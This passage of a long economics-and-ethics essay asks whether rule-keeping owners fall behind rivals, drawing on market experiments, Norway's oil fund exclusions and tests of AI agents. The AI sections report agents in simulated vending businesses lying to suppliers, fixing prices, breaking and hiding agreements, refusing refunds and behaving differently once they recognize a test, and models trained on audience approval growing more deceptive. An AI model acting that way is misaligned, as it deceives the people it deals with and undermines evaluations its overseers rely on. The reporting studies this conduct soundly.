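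Threats are a problem for any postponement. A participant in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* argues that those who can credibly threaten to burn down the world would keep their advantage even if negotiation were easy. The button game from that discussion is one example. An owner that saves all its welfare spending for the end is a better target, because a threat made before then puts all of that spending at risk.

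### Keeping the promise

The plan also fails if whoever controls the resources at the end no longer wants to spend them on welfare. Bostrom agrees with Shulman that error-correcting codes could make copying almost perfect, but values can also change when minds learn, add new abilities or combine with others, and their makers may be unable to foresee the effects. A society that prevented all such change would have to be completely static.

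The risk of losing the original purpose depends heavily on how often decision-makers hand over to successors. If each handover has a 1% chance of losing it, the purpose has a 90% chance of surviving ten handovers and a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. Hanson's colonists go through more handovers than Sandberg's probes, because they travel in short hops over many generations while the probes cross huge distances in a few.

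Bostrom suggests that an agent planning to change itself could first appoint a trusted copy with the power to reverse the change. Carlsmith points out that a rival that does not care what its successors value can skip such precautions and save the resources they use. The saving might be small, but in a race where a delay of one part in a hundred million is a disadvantage, slow checking would be a disadvantage too.

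Values may also erode even without a rival in space. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that people might gradually hand over society's functions to AI systems in ways that damage things worth preserving. Competition among firms now gives people cheaper and better products, but it may stop benefiting them once governments and economies no longer depend on human participation.

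Later generations might also break the promise for good reasons. One of Shulman's commenters found it bizarre to dictate values to beings who will live billions of years from now and will know better what they want. An owner could allow for this by passing on a looser instruction, such as "spend the resources on whatever you judge best after careful thought." But a looser instruction makes it harder to tell whether its successors have followed it.

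### When the competition ends

Shulman's Eudaimonians start spending on welfare once there is nothing left to claim, which is safe only if nobody can take what they have claimed. Sandberg assumes that nobody can take claimed resources, because defenders could destroy them before an invader got any use from them. An invader that wanted resources would lose by attacking, but one that only wanted destruction would not be deterred. In his 2008 chapter, Hanson also gives defenders the advantage, though he allows that long-distance weapons might destroy an oasis that nobody could conquer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that distance makes neighbours in space harder to reach and less worth attacking. It also mentions speculation that difficult terrain partly explains why South American states have fought relatively few wars.

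If attackers have the advantage instead, the competition continues after the last galaxy is taken. Resources spent on welfare would still be unavailable for defence, and power maximizers would be glad to keep the arms race going. The Eudaimonians would then have to suppress their inclinations forever, as Bostrom feared.

Even an owner with secure borders might keep waiting. Sandberg writes that most of the value of the universe's resources comes from using them in the far future, and that using them too early could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. One reason is that the universe will be colder, and computers can do more with the same energy at low temperatures. Shulman pointed out that an owner unable to defend its resources for that long could still do some good by spending them soon after the race. But if it cared only about the expected total, it would keep waiting even with a one-in-a-billion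 chance of holding on to them, and nobody would receive any help for almost the whole history of the universe.

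## Experiments in which people and AI agents can profit by breaking rules

An owner can put off its welfare spending until a contest is over, but it has to keep its prohibitions during the contest. Whether it will keep them is a separate question from how much keeping them costs. Suppose a shopkeeper could earn $100 a day by cheating customers and earns $98 by being honest, so honesty costs 2% of profit. If a rival opens next door and half the honest shopkeepers in town begin to cheat, honesty may still cost 2%. Conversely, someone may keep a promise even though keeping it ruins them.

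An owner that abandons a rule no longer falls behind competitors because of it, but also gives up whatever the rule protected. Experiments on people have mostly measured how often participants abandon a rule. Some recent tests of AI agents also record how much money each agent makes.

### Money for the death of a mouse

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered 787 people in Bonn money to let a laboratory mouse be killed. Some participants chose alone between taking 10 euros and saving the mouse. Others entered markets with either one buyer and one seller or many of each. There, buyers and sellers bargained over up to 20 euros, and a mouse died if a buyer and a seller agreed on a price.

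Among people who decided alone, 46% were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros. In a market where each person could trade only once, 76% were willing to do so. Prices fell sharply in the markets with many traders, so people there gave up less money if they refused to trade, yet more of them let the mouse die than among those who decided alone.

In the University of Bonn's *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk suggests that traders excuse themselves by thinking that someone else will make the trade if they don't. Szech adds that people decide similarly in markets and on their own when goods have no moral significance, because they don't need an excuse to trade them.

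Other economists doubted that trading explained the difference, because people who decided alone chose once, while traders had several rounds to get used to the idea. Later experiments that repeated the choice without a market suggested that repetition mattered more than trading. Some critics argued that the original results supported the opposite conclusion. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, also found a much smaller effect in their laboratory markets. Participants behaved slightly less fairly there than in comparable individual decisions, but adding competing sellers generally made little difference.

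Each person in the mouse market could make only one trade, so, unlike in a contest between owners, an unscrupulous trader could not grow richer by taking the deals that scrupulous traders refused. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in a market, but not whether the least scrupulous would eventually come to dominate it.

### Forty-five ways to ask the same question

A single experiment can mislead because its result depends on design choices that another researcher would have made differently. For *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore asked many research teams to design their own tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally. They randomly assigned 18,123 people to 45 of the designs and pooled the results.

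Competition made behaviour worse, but only by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average). If half of a group would cheat without competition, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 54%. The difference between deciding alone and trading in the mouse experiment was 0.6 on a roughly comparable scale. Results varied among the 45 designs far more than chance differences in who was recruited would explain, which is a good reason to trust the pooled estimate over any one striking result, including the mouse experiment.

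One of the teams had participants compete in a number-guessing game and found that losers then became more dishonest, while winners were as honest as before, as the team reported in The Conversation (2023). An average across all participants would hide this difference. The effect on losers was 0.34 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of cheats from 50% to about 63%. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, and nobody had yet replicated it. If it holds up, an owner whose scruples make it fall behind could end up abandoning them, because it would be among the losers.

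### When competition leaves conduct unchanged

Theory also gives a reason to expect small effects. *The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2024) models companies that choose both a price and how ethically to produce. Customers can see both choices, and some will pay more for ethical goods. The owners care about profit and about the consequences of what they make.

In a simplified example of the model, a cleaner process adds $1 to the cost of each unit. Customers will pay 60 cents more for a unit made that way, and the owner values the avoided damage at 50 cents per unit. The owner chooses the clean process because it gains $1.10 per unit and pays $1. If new rivals enter, the price falls and the company may sell less, but the gain and the added cost per unit stay the same. An owner that valued the avoided damage at only 30 cents would choose the dirty process, however few rivals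 it had.

Dewatripont and Tirole call this an irrelevance result in their 2022 working paper. They use it to argue against the claim that competition erodes morality because each supplier can say that someone else would do the harm anyway. A company that makes the sale still decides how to produce that unit.

Competition does matter to a company that has no profit left. In the example, the owner earns 40 cents less per unit with the clean process than with the dirty one, because customers pay for only part of the extra cost. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that each unit the company sells in a year requires $20 of capital.

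| Profit per unit with the dirty process | Profit per unit with the clean process | Yearly return, dirty and clean |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.60 | 10% and 8% |
| $0.50 | $0.10 | 2.5% and 0.5% |
| $0.30 | −$0.10 | 1.5% and −0.5% |

The return gap is 2 percentage points in every row, so the clean company falls behind its rival at the same pace however intense the competition is. But in the last row the clean company is losing money, and must lower its standards, find a donor or close. This agrees with Dewatripont and Tirole's finding that intense competition doesn't change the behaviour of profitable suppliers but may reduce the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits, which they suggest may need protection.

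An owner with a strict side constraint is likely to be one of those highly ethical suppliers, because it keeps its rule even when neither its customers nor its own cost-benefit analysis would justify the expense. Such an owner can take little reassurance from the irrelevance result, which covers owners who weigh consequences.

*The Morality of Markets. A Critique* (2025) disputes the optimistic reading of this result. It argues that markets transmit people's moral values imperfectly and so produce too little ethical conduct, even when some suppliers are highly ethical. It also argues that competition helps less ethical suppliers drive out the most ethical ones. This would worsen conduct in the market even if no company became less ethical. Experiments like those of Huber and colleagues could miss this effect because they measure how individuals respond to competition, not which companies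 survive it.

### Training language models to win an audience

AI developers can train an agent on whatever succeeded, which changes its conduct more directly than competition changes a person's. El and Zou (2025) did this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, in simulations of selling, election campaigning and social media. The title refers to an essay about competitions that force everyone to sacrifice what they value.

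A language model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story. Another language model played an audience of twenty people, who each said which message they preferred and why. The simpler of two training methods taught the first model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what the audience would say. El and Zou then had the trained model compete with its untrained version on 1,024 new items in each setting, and used a stronger language model to detect misconduct.

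The table gives the results with text feedback. A model that was no better than before would win 50% of its contests.

| Setting | Model | Contests won after training | Type of misconduct | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
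| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

El and Zou also looked for populist rhetoric in election messages and for encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media. Misconduct rose in 18 of 20 comparisons across both models and both training methods. In one example, a trained model advertised a watch case as silicone although the product description named no material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the news article said at least 78.

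The paper's best-known figures are relative increases, which make small absolute changes look large. The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these come from different training methods. The method that raised sales most increased misrepresentation by 5.7%. The 14% rise is the increase from 2.28% to 2.60% in the table, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand.

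These figures also give a rough upper limit on how much deception could have contributed to success. If the trained Llama had lost every contest in which its sales pitch was misleading, it would still have won about 53%, so most of its advantage must have come from something else, such as better writing. For Qwen on social media, the same calculation lowers the win rate from 57.5% to 52.7%, so false statements might account for more than half of the gain. In elections, a quarter or more of the messages were populist, so by this calculation populism could have produced the whole advantage. These limits would be higher if the detector missed many misleading messages.

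Honesty may therefore have reduced these models' sales only slightly, yet training for sales made them less honest, even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful. An owner that trains its agents only on success could likewise weaken a rule that they could have kept following without much less success.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies, the trained models still won more contests, but misconduct increased less consistently, in only 13 of 20 comparisons. Misrepresentation and populism increased on average with both audiences. With the second audience, election disinformation didn't change on average, and harmful encouragement fell slightly.

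### Simulated vending machines

A sales pitch can win an audience's approval without making a profit, and it offers few ways to cheat. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark of 2023 was an early attempt to measure reward against ethical conduct over a series of decisions, using text adventure games. More recent tests put agents in charge of simulated companies.

The company Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, each agent gets $500 and a vending machine to run for a simulated year. The agent looks for suppliers on the internet, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent. Andon Labs tells the agent that only its final bank balance counts. In a second version, the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can write to each other.

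Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to test 20 models this way. They neither told the agents to break rules nor forbade it. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that agents invented company policies to avoid accepting returns and colluded with competitors on prices. Three agents formed a cartel, which fell apart when one member caught another undercutting it.

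The agents in that study also had to pay for the computing they used to think. Many stopped weighing refund requests carefully and began to reject most of them, often without reading them. This suggests that rules can add expenses as well as rule out some profits. An owner that wants to treat customers fairly has to pay to work out what fairness requires in each case, though a simple rule such as always paying small refunds would need less thought.

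#### Profits beside conduct

If dishonesty were the main source of profit, the most dishonest agents would be the richest. The table compares several models from 2026, using balances and descriptions from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and related reports. The GPT models come from OpenAI, the Claude models from Anthropic and Grok from xAI.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
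|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about thirty times, but lied to suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices and never agreed to fix prices |

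The models with the cleanest records rank at the top and the bottom. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, so the label excludes ordinary mistakes.

GPT-6 Astra's success shows that an honest agent can earn more than dishonest rivals. But Astra may have been better at business, and it might have earned even more by lying. The principled owner in the opening comparison has no advantage in ability, because its rival runs equally capable systems.

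The same problem affects comparisons between successive models from one company. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reports that Claude Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models, and showed none of their other deceptive or power-seeking conduct. It also earned much less. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its vending machine nearly empty, and both failures are unrelated to scruples. It earned considerably more when Andon Labs changed only how much it reasoned, by reducing it.

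Opus 4.7 also bargained suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. This difference is harder to classify, because a negotiator can get lower prices through honest skill or by lying, and the final balance doesn't separate the two.

#### What a lie can earn

Individual negotiations give a better idea of what a lie is worth. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda and asked its supplier to lower the price to $1.00. The supplier refused. Opus then told another supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

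The lie coincided with a saving of 35 cents a can, about a quarter of the price. A rule against lying could have cost at most that much per can on this purchase, and perhaps much less, because the second supplier might have offered $1.00 to anyone who asked. To find out, someone would have to replay the negotiation with an honest request.

Collusion is different because an agent that refuses to fix prices can benefit when its rivals do. In the Arena, customers almost always choose the cheapest machine. If two agents agree to charge $2.50 for a drink, a third that stays out can sell at $2.40 and take most of their customers. An agent with a rule against collusion can then earn as much as it would by joining the cartel and keeping its promise, or even more.

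In the five Arena games described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only agent to propose price-fixing. It finished behind both Opus 4.8, which accepted such offers, and GPT-5.5, which never did. Five games are too few to show that collusion caused its defeat, and Fable 5 also did poorly when it had no competitors.

An unscrupulous agent can also join a cartel and cheat on it. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks, then lowered its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus eventually matched the price, so Sol's advantage was temporary, but an agent that kept its promises would not have gained it.

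According to the technology site TechFeed, Andon Labs counted 11 broken agreements by Opus 5 in these games, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Opus hid one of its breaches from Kimi for a week, while both rivals undercut Kimi's prices. Most of the cost to Kimi came from trusting a dishonest partner, and it could have avoided that trust without breaking a promise itself.

### Reasons to keep a rule

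Agents can keep the same rule for different reasons, and the reason affects how long they keep it. Andon Labs observed that Opus 4.8 seemed to turn down unethical actions for fear of punishment, while an earlier Claude model had spoken of ethics and integrity. An agent that obeys for fear of punishment has no reason to obey once it learns that nobody is enforcing the rule.

Enforcement in the simulation was weak. In the July games, agents could report each other to a simulated head office, which always replied that it might or might not act, and never did. There were also no courts to break up a cartel and no customers who could organize a boycott. A prohibition therefore looks like a greater competitive disadvantage there than it would under effective law.

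Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it in the same run as a way to stabilize the market. But it refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily others could detect an act, not on how much harm the act would do, but warns against reading too much into one test.

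In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people delegate tasks in which they could profit by cheating. AI agents were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Adding a prohibition written for the specific task made the AI agents comply less often, but usually did not stop them entirely. A perfectly obedient agent would follow its owner's ban on cheating, but it would also follow any order to cheat.

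### One model with and without a rule

Researchers could measure the cost of a rule most clearly by running the same model many times in the same market and forbidding it to lie in half of the runs. Any systematic difference in profit would then come from the instruction, not from differences in ability. Soltes and Jung gave their agents no such instruction, so their results show what agents do when nobody forbids misconduct.

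Even this experiment could underestimate the cost. If the instructed agents still lied half as often as the others, the difference in profit would reflect only partial obedience. Researchers would have to check how often the agents lied and estimate how much profit full obedience would have cost. They would also want to give the agents time to find honest substitutes for lying, such as switching to cheaper suppliers.

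Profits also vary a lot from one run to the next. GPT-6 Astra's average balance on the leaderboard is $15,515, plus or minus $1,074, over five runs. If the $1,074 is the standard deviation between runs, researchers would need about 30 runs with the rule and 30 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% reduction in the balance. If it is the uncertainty in the average, they would need about 150 of each. A run with Astra costs $810, so the experiment would cost about $49,000 in the first case and $243,000 in the second. Detecting a 0.5% reduction would take a hundred times as many runs.

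Small differences between models are hard to interpret when a model's results vary widely. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on the vending test while inventing competing bids and breaking truces. But its average balance was only $245 higher than Opus 4.7's, a difference far smaller than the variation in either model's results.

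Agents may also behave differently because they know they are in a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognized Vending-Bench and remembered details from a paper about it. Claude suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customers' complaints for test questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale discounts, and finished twelfth. Other agents that knew they were in a test have excused misconduct by saying that simulated customers cannot suffer. A suspicious agent might therefore be too cautious or too ruthless, and a rule would appear to reduce profits by a different amount in each case.

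### Profits with nowhere to go

Whether a loss compounds depends on what an agent can do with its profits. A vending machine holds a limited amount of stock and serves the customers of one location. Early in the year, an agent with little cash can buy more stock if it saves money on an order. Once it can afford to keep the machine full, extra money mostly sits in its bank account. From then on, lying to save 35 cents per can brings in a roughly fixed sum each year, however much money the agent already has.

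The same lies could cause a compounding difference if the agent were free to keep buying machines. Suppose a machine returns 30% a year to an honest owner and 33% to a dishonest one, and both spend all their profits on more machines. The honest owner would have 2.3% fewer machines than the dishonest one after one year, and 20% fewer after ten. A one-year test would show only the 2.3% gap, which normal variation between runs would probably hide, and couldn't show whether the gap would keep growing.

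Agents sometimes find ways to expand. In the July Arena games, Opus 5 started a wholesale business without being told to, and offered rivals discounts if they followed its retail prices. Fable 5 planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies. These moves suggest that the most profitable forbidden actions may be ones that let an agent control its rivals. A longer test with more room for growth would measure this better than a count of false price quotes.

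In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began on November 30, 2026, three models had to think up their own businesses and run them with real money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Every agent had to offer easy refunds and avoid contacting strangers to sell them things. Because the rules were the same for all agents, the test could not show what they cost.

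All 15 businesses lost money, so there was no profit to reinvest. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent little on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service. When every available venture loses money, an agent whose scruples keep it from doing much can lose less than its competitors. We can infer little from this result about a growing economy, where an agent that does nothing falls behind.

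None of these AI experiments gave an agent a welfare budget. Refunds are the closest equivalent, but an agent that refuses to return money it owes is breaking a rule rather than spending less on charity. Researchers could test welfare spending fairly easily in Vending-Bench. One group of agents might give away a dollar a day, or $365 over the year, which is 2.4% of GPT-6 Astra's average balance. A second group might give away a fixed share of its balance every month, and a third might give the whole year's donations on the last day. With only one machine to fill, the three groups might end up almost equally rich. With unlimited machines and several simulated decades, researchers could see whether the agents that gave a fixed sum stopped falling behind while those that gave a fixed share kept falling behind.

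## Observed funds: excluding investments, paying out and waiting

Norway's state investment fund has published results for decades, long enough for a small yearly loss to add up. Its owner holds both kinds of value, since the fund excludes certain companies on ethical grounds and the government uses its money to pay for public services. At the end of 2025 it was worth 21,268 billion kroner (about $2 trillion), making it the largest fund of its kind. The Ministry of Finance sets its rules, and the central bank, Norges Bank, invests the money.

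### Norway's two rules

The state pays its net income from oil and gas into the fund, then withdraws enough to cover the deficit its budget would have without oil. In *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026), the Norwegian Ministry of Finance says that withdrawals should over time follow the fund's expected return after inflation, which the ministry puts at 3% a year. In a normal year they should be well below that, so that the government keeps money in reserve for a slump. The ministry expected the fund to pay for about 27% of the central government's budget in 2026.

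If an owner withdraws its whole real return each year, its fortune stays the same size in real terms. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's fund, has written that the fund could in principle last forever if managed this way. But a rival that started at the same size, earned the same 3% real return and reinvested it would be about twice the fund's size after 23 years and nearly twenty times its size after a century. Norway has not yet experienced this effect because oil money is still coming in. In 2025 the state paid 327 billion kroner more into the fund than it took out.

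The exclusion rules come in two kinds. In *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*, the Council on Ethics, an independent body that investigates companies for the fund, describes how they worked until late 2025. Under the product rules, the fund had to exclude makers of certain weapons, tobacco and cannabis, and Norges Bank could exclude companies with large coal businesses. Under the conduct rules, Norges Bank could exclude companies that posed an unacceptable risk of contributing to serious wrongs, such as human rights abuses, severe environmental damage or gross corruption. It could also keep the shares and press the company to change.

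The council judged each case without considering money, as someone who holds a side constraint would. Norges Bank had more freedom, so the conduct rules were less strict than the bans on weapons and tobacco.

The ministry says that the fund's only purpose is long-term saving, and that political priorities belong in the government's budget. This is much like Friedman's division of roles, in which the company earns money and its shareholders do the giving. The exclusions don't fit this division, because they restrict how the fund earns money.

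### What the exclusions have cost

Norges Bank Investment Management estimates the cost of excluding companies by comparing the share index that the fund follows with the same index before the exclusions. *Responsible investment 2025* reports that from 2006 to 2025 the product rules lowered the index's return by 0.04 percentage points a year and the conduct rules raised it by 0.01, so together the exclusions lowered it by 0.03 points a year. That is less than the fund's management costs, which were 0.038% of its value in 2025.

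The previous year's report, Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2024*, has a breakdown by reason. The table shows the main ones.

| Reason for exclusion | Companies | Value of their shares, in billions of kroner | Effect on yearly return, 2006–2024, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 16 | 151 | −0.03 |
| Tobacco | 18 | 77 | −0.01 |
| Coal | 66 | 90 | 0.00 |
| Severe environmental damage | 28 | 42 | +0.02 |
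| All reasons | 171 | 392 | −0.01 |

The effect of an exclusion on the return is roughly

w × d

where w is the share of the portfolio that the excluded companies would have made up, and d is how much more they return than the rest. The fund aims to hold 70% of its money in shares, so at the end of 2024 the 171 companies would have made up about 2.8% of its shareholdings. To cost the fund 0.03 points a year, they would have to beat the other companies by only about 1 point. To cost as much as a 3% withdrawal, they would have to beat them by more than 100 points every year.

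The estimates have changed a good deal. CIO's *Tobacco, Weapons Exclusions Reduce Norway Fund’s Returns* reports that, for 2006 to 2017, the manager put the effect of the product rules at −0.10 points a year and of the conduct rules at +0.04. That net loss of 0.06 points a year adds up to about 0.7% of the portfolio over twelve years, and a loss of 0.03 points a year adds up to about 0.6% over twenty. If the manager calculated both estimates the same way, the exclusions cost nothing on balance between 2018 and 2025.

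Within that period there were good and bad years. The exclusions raised the index's return by 0.30 points in 2024. Then the shortfall since 2006 went from 0.98 to 2.42 points in a single year. (These are shares of the index's value in 2006, which has since multiplied, so they look larger than the yearly figures.)

#### A gain that a prohibition cannot cause

The conduct rules appear to have made money. Excluding investments can never improve the best available portfolio, but the manager compares the fund with an index, which is not the best portfolio anyone could have chosen, so a fund that excludes some investments can still beat it. A growth maximizer that foresaw which polluters would do badly would have avoided them too.

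Since 2012, Norges Bank has itself made 633 decisions to sell or avoid companies for purely financial reasons, often because it expected corruption or pollution to be expensive later. In 2018, for instance, it sold its shares in a steel producer where dozens of workers had been injured in one incident. The shares tracked the market for some years and then fell behind, and by 2025 the sale had gained the fund 115 million kroner. Norges Bank estimates that the decisions together have added about 0.01 percentage points a year to its return on shares, though they cost it 0.04 percentage points in 2025.

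It also uses language models to search for signs of forced labour, fraud or corruption at companies it has just invested in, and says it has several times sold before other investors reacted. A conduct rule is easier to keep when these searches take less work, but a growth maximizer can also use them to find which offenders are bad investments. It would avoid those companies anyway, so the rule does not constrain the fund's choices there. Tobacco and weapons companies are different because they can be well run, law-abiding and very profitable.

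### Both losses in one formula

Exclusions and withdrawals both take a share of wealth each year, so the formula for spending a fixed share applies to both. The table compares an owner that bears each loss with a rival that reinvests everything and, apart from that loss, earns the same return. The third row covers a government that keeps its withdrawals well below the expected return.

| Yearly loss | Size relative to rival after 20 years | After 100 years | How long a 9-to-1 lead lasts |
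|---|---|---|---|
| All exclusions, 0.03% | 99.4% | 97% | 7,300 years |
| Product rules alone, 0.04% | 99.2% | 96% | 5,500 years |
| Withdrawals of 2% | 67% | 14% | 110 years |
| Withdrawals of 3% | 55% | 5% | 73 years |

Both losses compound, but the loss from withdrawals is about 140 times as large as the loss from exclusions. At the fund's size at the end of 2025, the exclusions, which apply only to the 70% of the fund that is in shares, cost about 4.5 billion kroner a year, and a 3% withdrawal would come to 638 billion.

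Norway could reduce the larger loss at any time by withdrawing less, but it would then have to raise taxes or cut services, which may be very hard for a country that pays for a quarter of its budget this way. Tollersrud (2026), in *Mer butikk, mindre etikk?* ("More business, less ethics?"), asks whether Norway's dependence on the fund means it can no longer afford its ethical principles. On these figures, it can still afford them, since dropping every exclusion would raise the sustainable withdrawal from 3% to about 3.02%. But Norway's spending on welfare does tempt it to relax its prohibitions, because any loss of return now looks like a loss to schools and hospitals.

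### The review of 2025 and 2026

The exclusions came under pressure in 2025, after journalists revealed that the fund owned shares in companies with links to Israel's war in Gaza. The fund then excluded Caterpillar, an American company whose construction machinery the Israeli military used. Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, feared that the same reasoning could force the fund to sell its shares in some of the world's largest companies, which he said would conflict with its purpose as a broad global index fund.

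In early November 2025 parliament asked the government to review the ethical rules. On 7 November the ministry appointed a committee and issued temporary guidelines. These allowed Norges Bank to lift old exclusions but not make new ones. The Council on Ethics kept investigating companies, but it could only pass its findings to Norges Bank and no longer published them. At the time, the bank was about to carry out decisions to exclude five more companies.

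Technology companies mattered because of their size. Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta were five of the fund's six largest shareholdings in 2024. Suppose the council's reasoning had led the fund to exclude companies that made up 15% of its shares. If those companies then beat the rest by 4 points a year, the exclusion would lower the fund's return by 0.6 points a year, twenty times as much as all the existing exclusions combined, and a 9-to-1 lead would last 370 years. If they fell behind by 4 points a year, the fund would gain as much. Nobody can know which would happen, so the exclusion would add a large risk even if its expected cost were zero.

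*Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet* (2026), a report for Norway's main trade union confederation, LO, gives this risk of straying far from the index as a central reason for the review. The government therefore suspended its rules to avoid a cost that had not yet occurred.

#### What the committee proposed

The committee, led by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on 15 October 2026. The fullest English summary is *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), published by NHH, the business school where one of the members teaches. The committee wants Norges Bank to try to influence a company first and exclude it only if that fails. The Council on Ethics would still assess companies but would no longer recommend what to do about them.

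The committee would also let the fund invest in some makers of nuclear weapons, provided they are based in a country that is allied with Norway and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as a nuclear-weapon state. Tveitdal (2026) reports in *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* that these countries are the United States, Britain and France. The committee reasons that NATO relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack. The same article describes a proposal that financial considerations should sometimes outweigh ethical ones, because extensive exclusions could limit the fund's opportunities and weaken its long-term return. The committee would leave the rules on coal and greenhouse gas emissions as they are.

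The proposal on financial considerations changes the character of the rules most. Norges Bank would weigh profits against wrongs, which a side constraint does not allow. The committee sees this as balancing two ethical duties, since the fund's first duty is to contribute to the welfare of present and future generations. That position is coherent if all of the owner's values are goals.

Such a test would favour the largest companies. Excluding a small plantation company that uses forced labour can hardly affect the fund's return, because w is tiny, but excluding a company that makes up 5% of the fund's shares could. Schjerva (2026) makes a similar complaint in the opinion piece *Belønner vi bølla i det Hvite hus?* ("Are we rewarding the bully in the White House?"), saying that Google, Microsoft, Tesla and other big technology companies may in practice be largely safe from exclusion.

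#### The critics

The nuclear proposal drew the angriest response. The Red Cross called it a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). Raymond Johansen, head of the aid organization Norwegian People's Aid, said that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity has not understood how dangerous they now are. Stoltenberg replied that it is a paradox for Norway to rely on NATO's nuclear weapons while its fund cannot invest in the companies that make them. Norway's News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026) reported that only the right-wing Progress Party was clearly enthusiastic. The Greens and the Socialist Left, whose votes the minority government needs for its budget, were firmly opposed.

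Another critic, the Financial Times commentator Martin Sandbu, said that weakening the council would invite political interests in Norway and abroad to put more pressure on the government. This seems right, because lobbying is pointless against a rule with no exceptions but could succeed once a company can argue that it is too valuable to exclude. Sandbu added that Norway would damage its reputation by deciding it could not afford ethical investment when it had never been richer. According to LO's report, a United Nations working group had already objected in March 2026, arguing that a fund should be able to sell its shares in companies that violate international norms.

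Cecilie Hellestveit, an expert in international law, resigned from the Council on Ethics after eleven years when the government suspended its work. Interviewed in *Hvorfor bytte ut et vinnerlag?* ("Why replace a winning team?"; Yttredal, 2026), she defends the council's exclusions under the old system as good business as well as good ethics. The estimates support the business claim for the conduct rules but not for weapons and tobacco.

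The government will now consult the public before it puts a proposal to parliament. The pensions magazine IPE (2026) expected a final decision in 2027.

### Why weapons became expensive

Bans on arms makers came under pressure across Europe because defence shares outperformed the wider market. Over ten years, global shares returned 198% (about 11.5% a year) and defence shares 320% (about 15.4% a year), according to IPE. Most of that difference arose after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Without its ban, the Norwegian fund would have had about 1.1% of its shareholdings in weapons makers, so a gap of 3.9 percentage points a year would reduce its annual return by about 0.04 points, close to the manager's own estimate.

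The war in Ukraine, rather than anything the investors did, made these bans more expensive, and several funds then changed their rules. The Danish pension fund PFA lifted its ban on large European arms companies in 2022, and says its defence investments returned 371% over the next 34 months, compared with 38% for a world index. KPA Pension in Sweden gave up a ban that dated from the 1990s. Its managers cited a change in their clients' views since the invasion, not lost profits, but the two motives are hard to separate when the same event makes an industry both more profitable and more popular.

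Other funds tightened their restrictions on defence. The Church of England's pension fund excluded companies that earned more than 10% of their revenue from defence, then lowered the limit to 5%. The London borough of Waltham Forest decided to end all of its pension fund's investment in defence after advisers found that this would not do significant financial harm.

### Tobacco, alcohol and gambling

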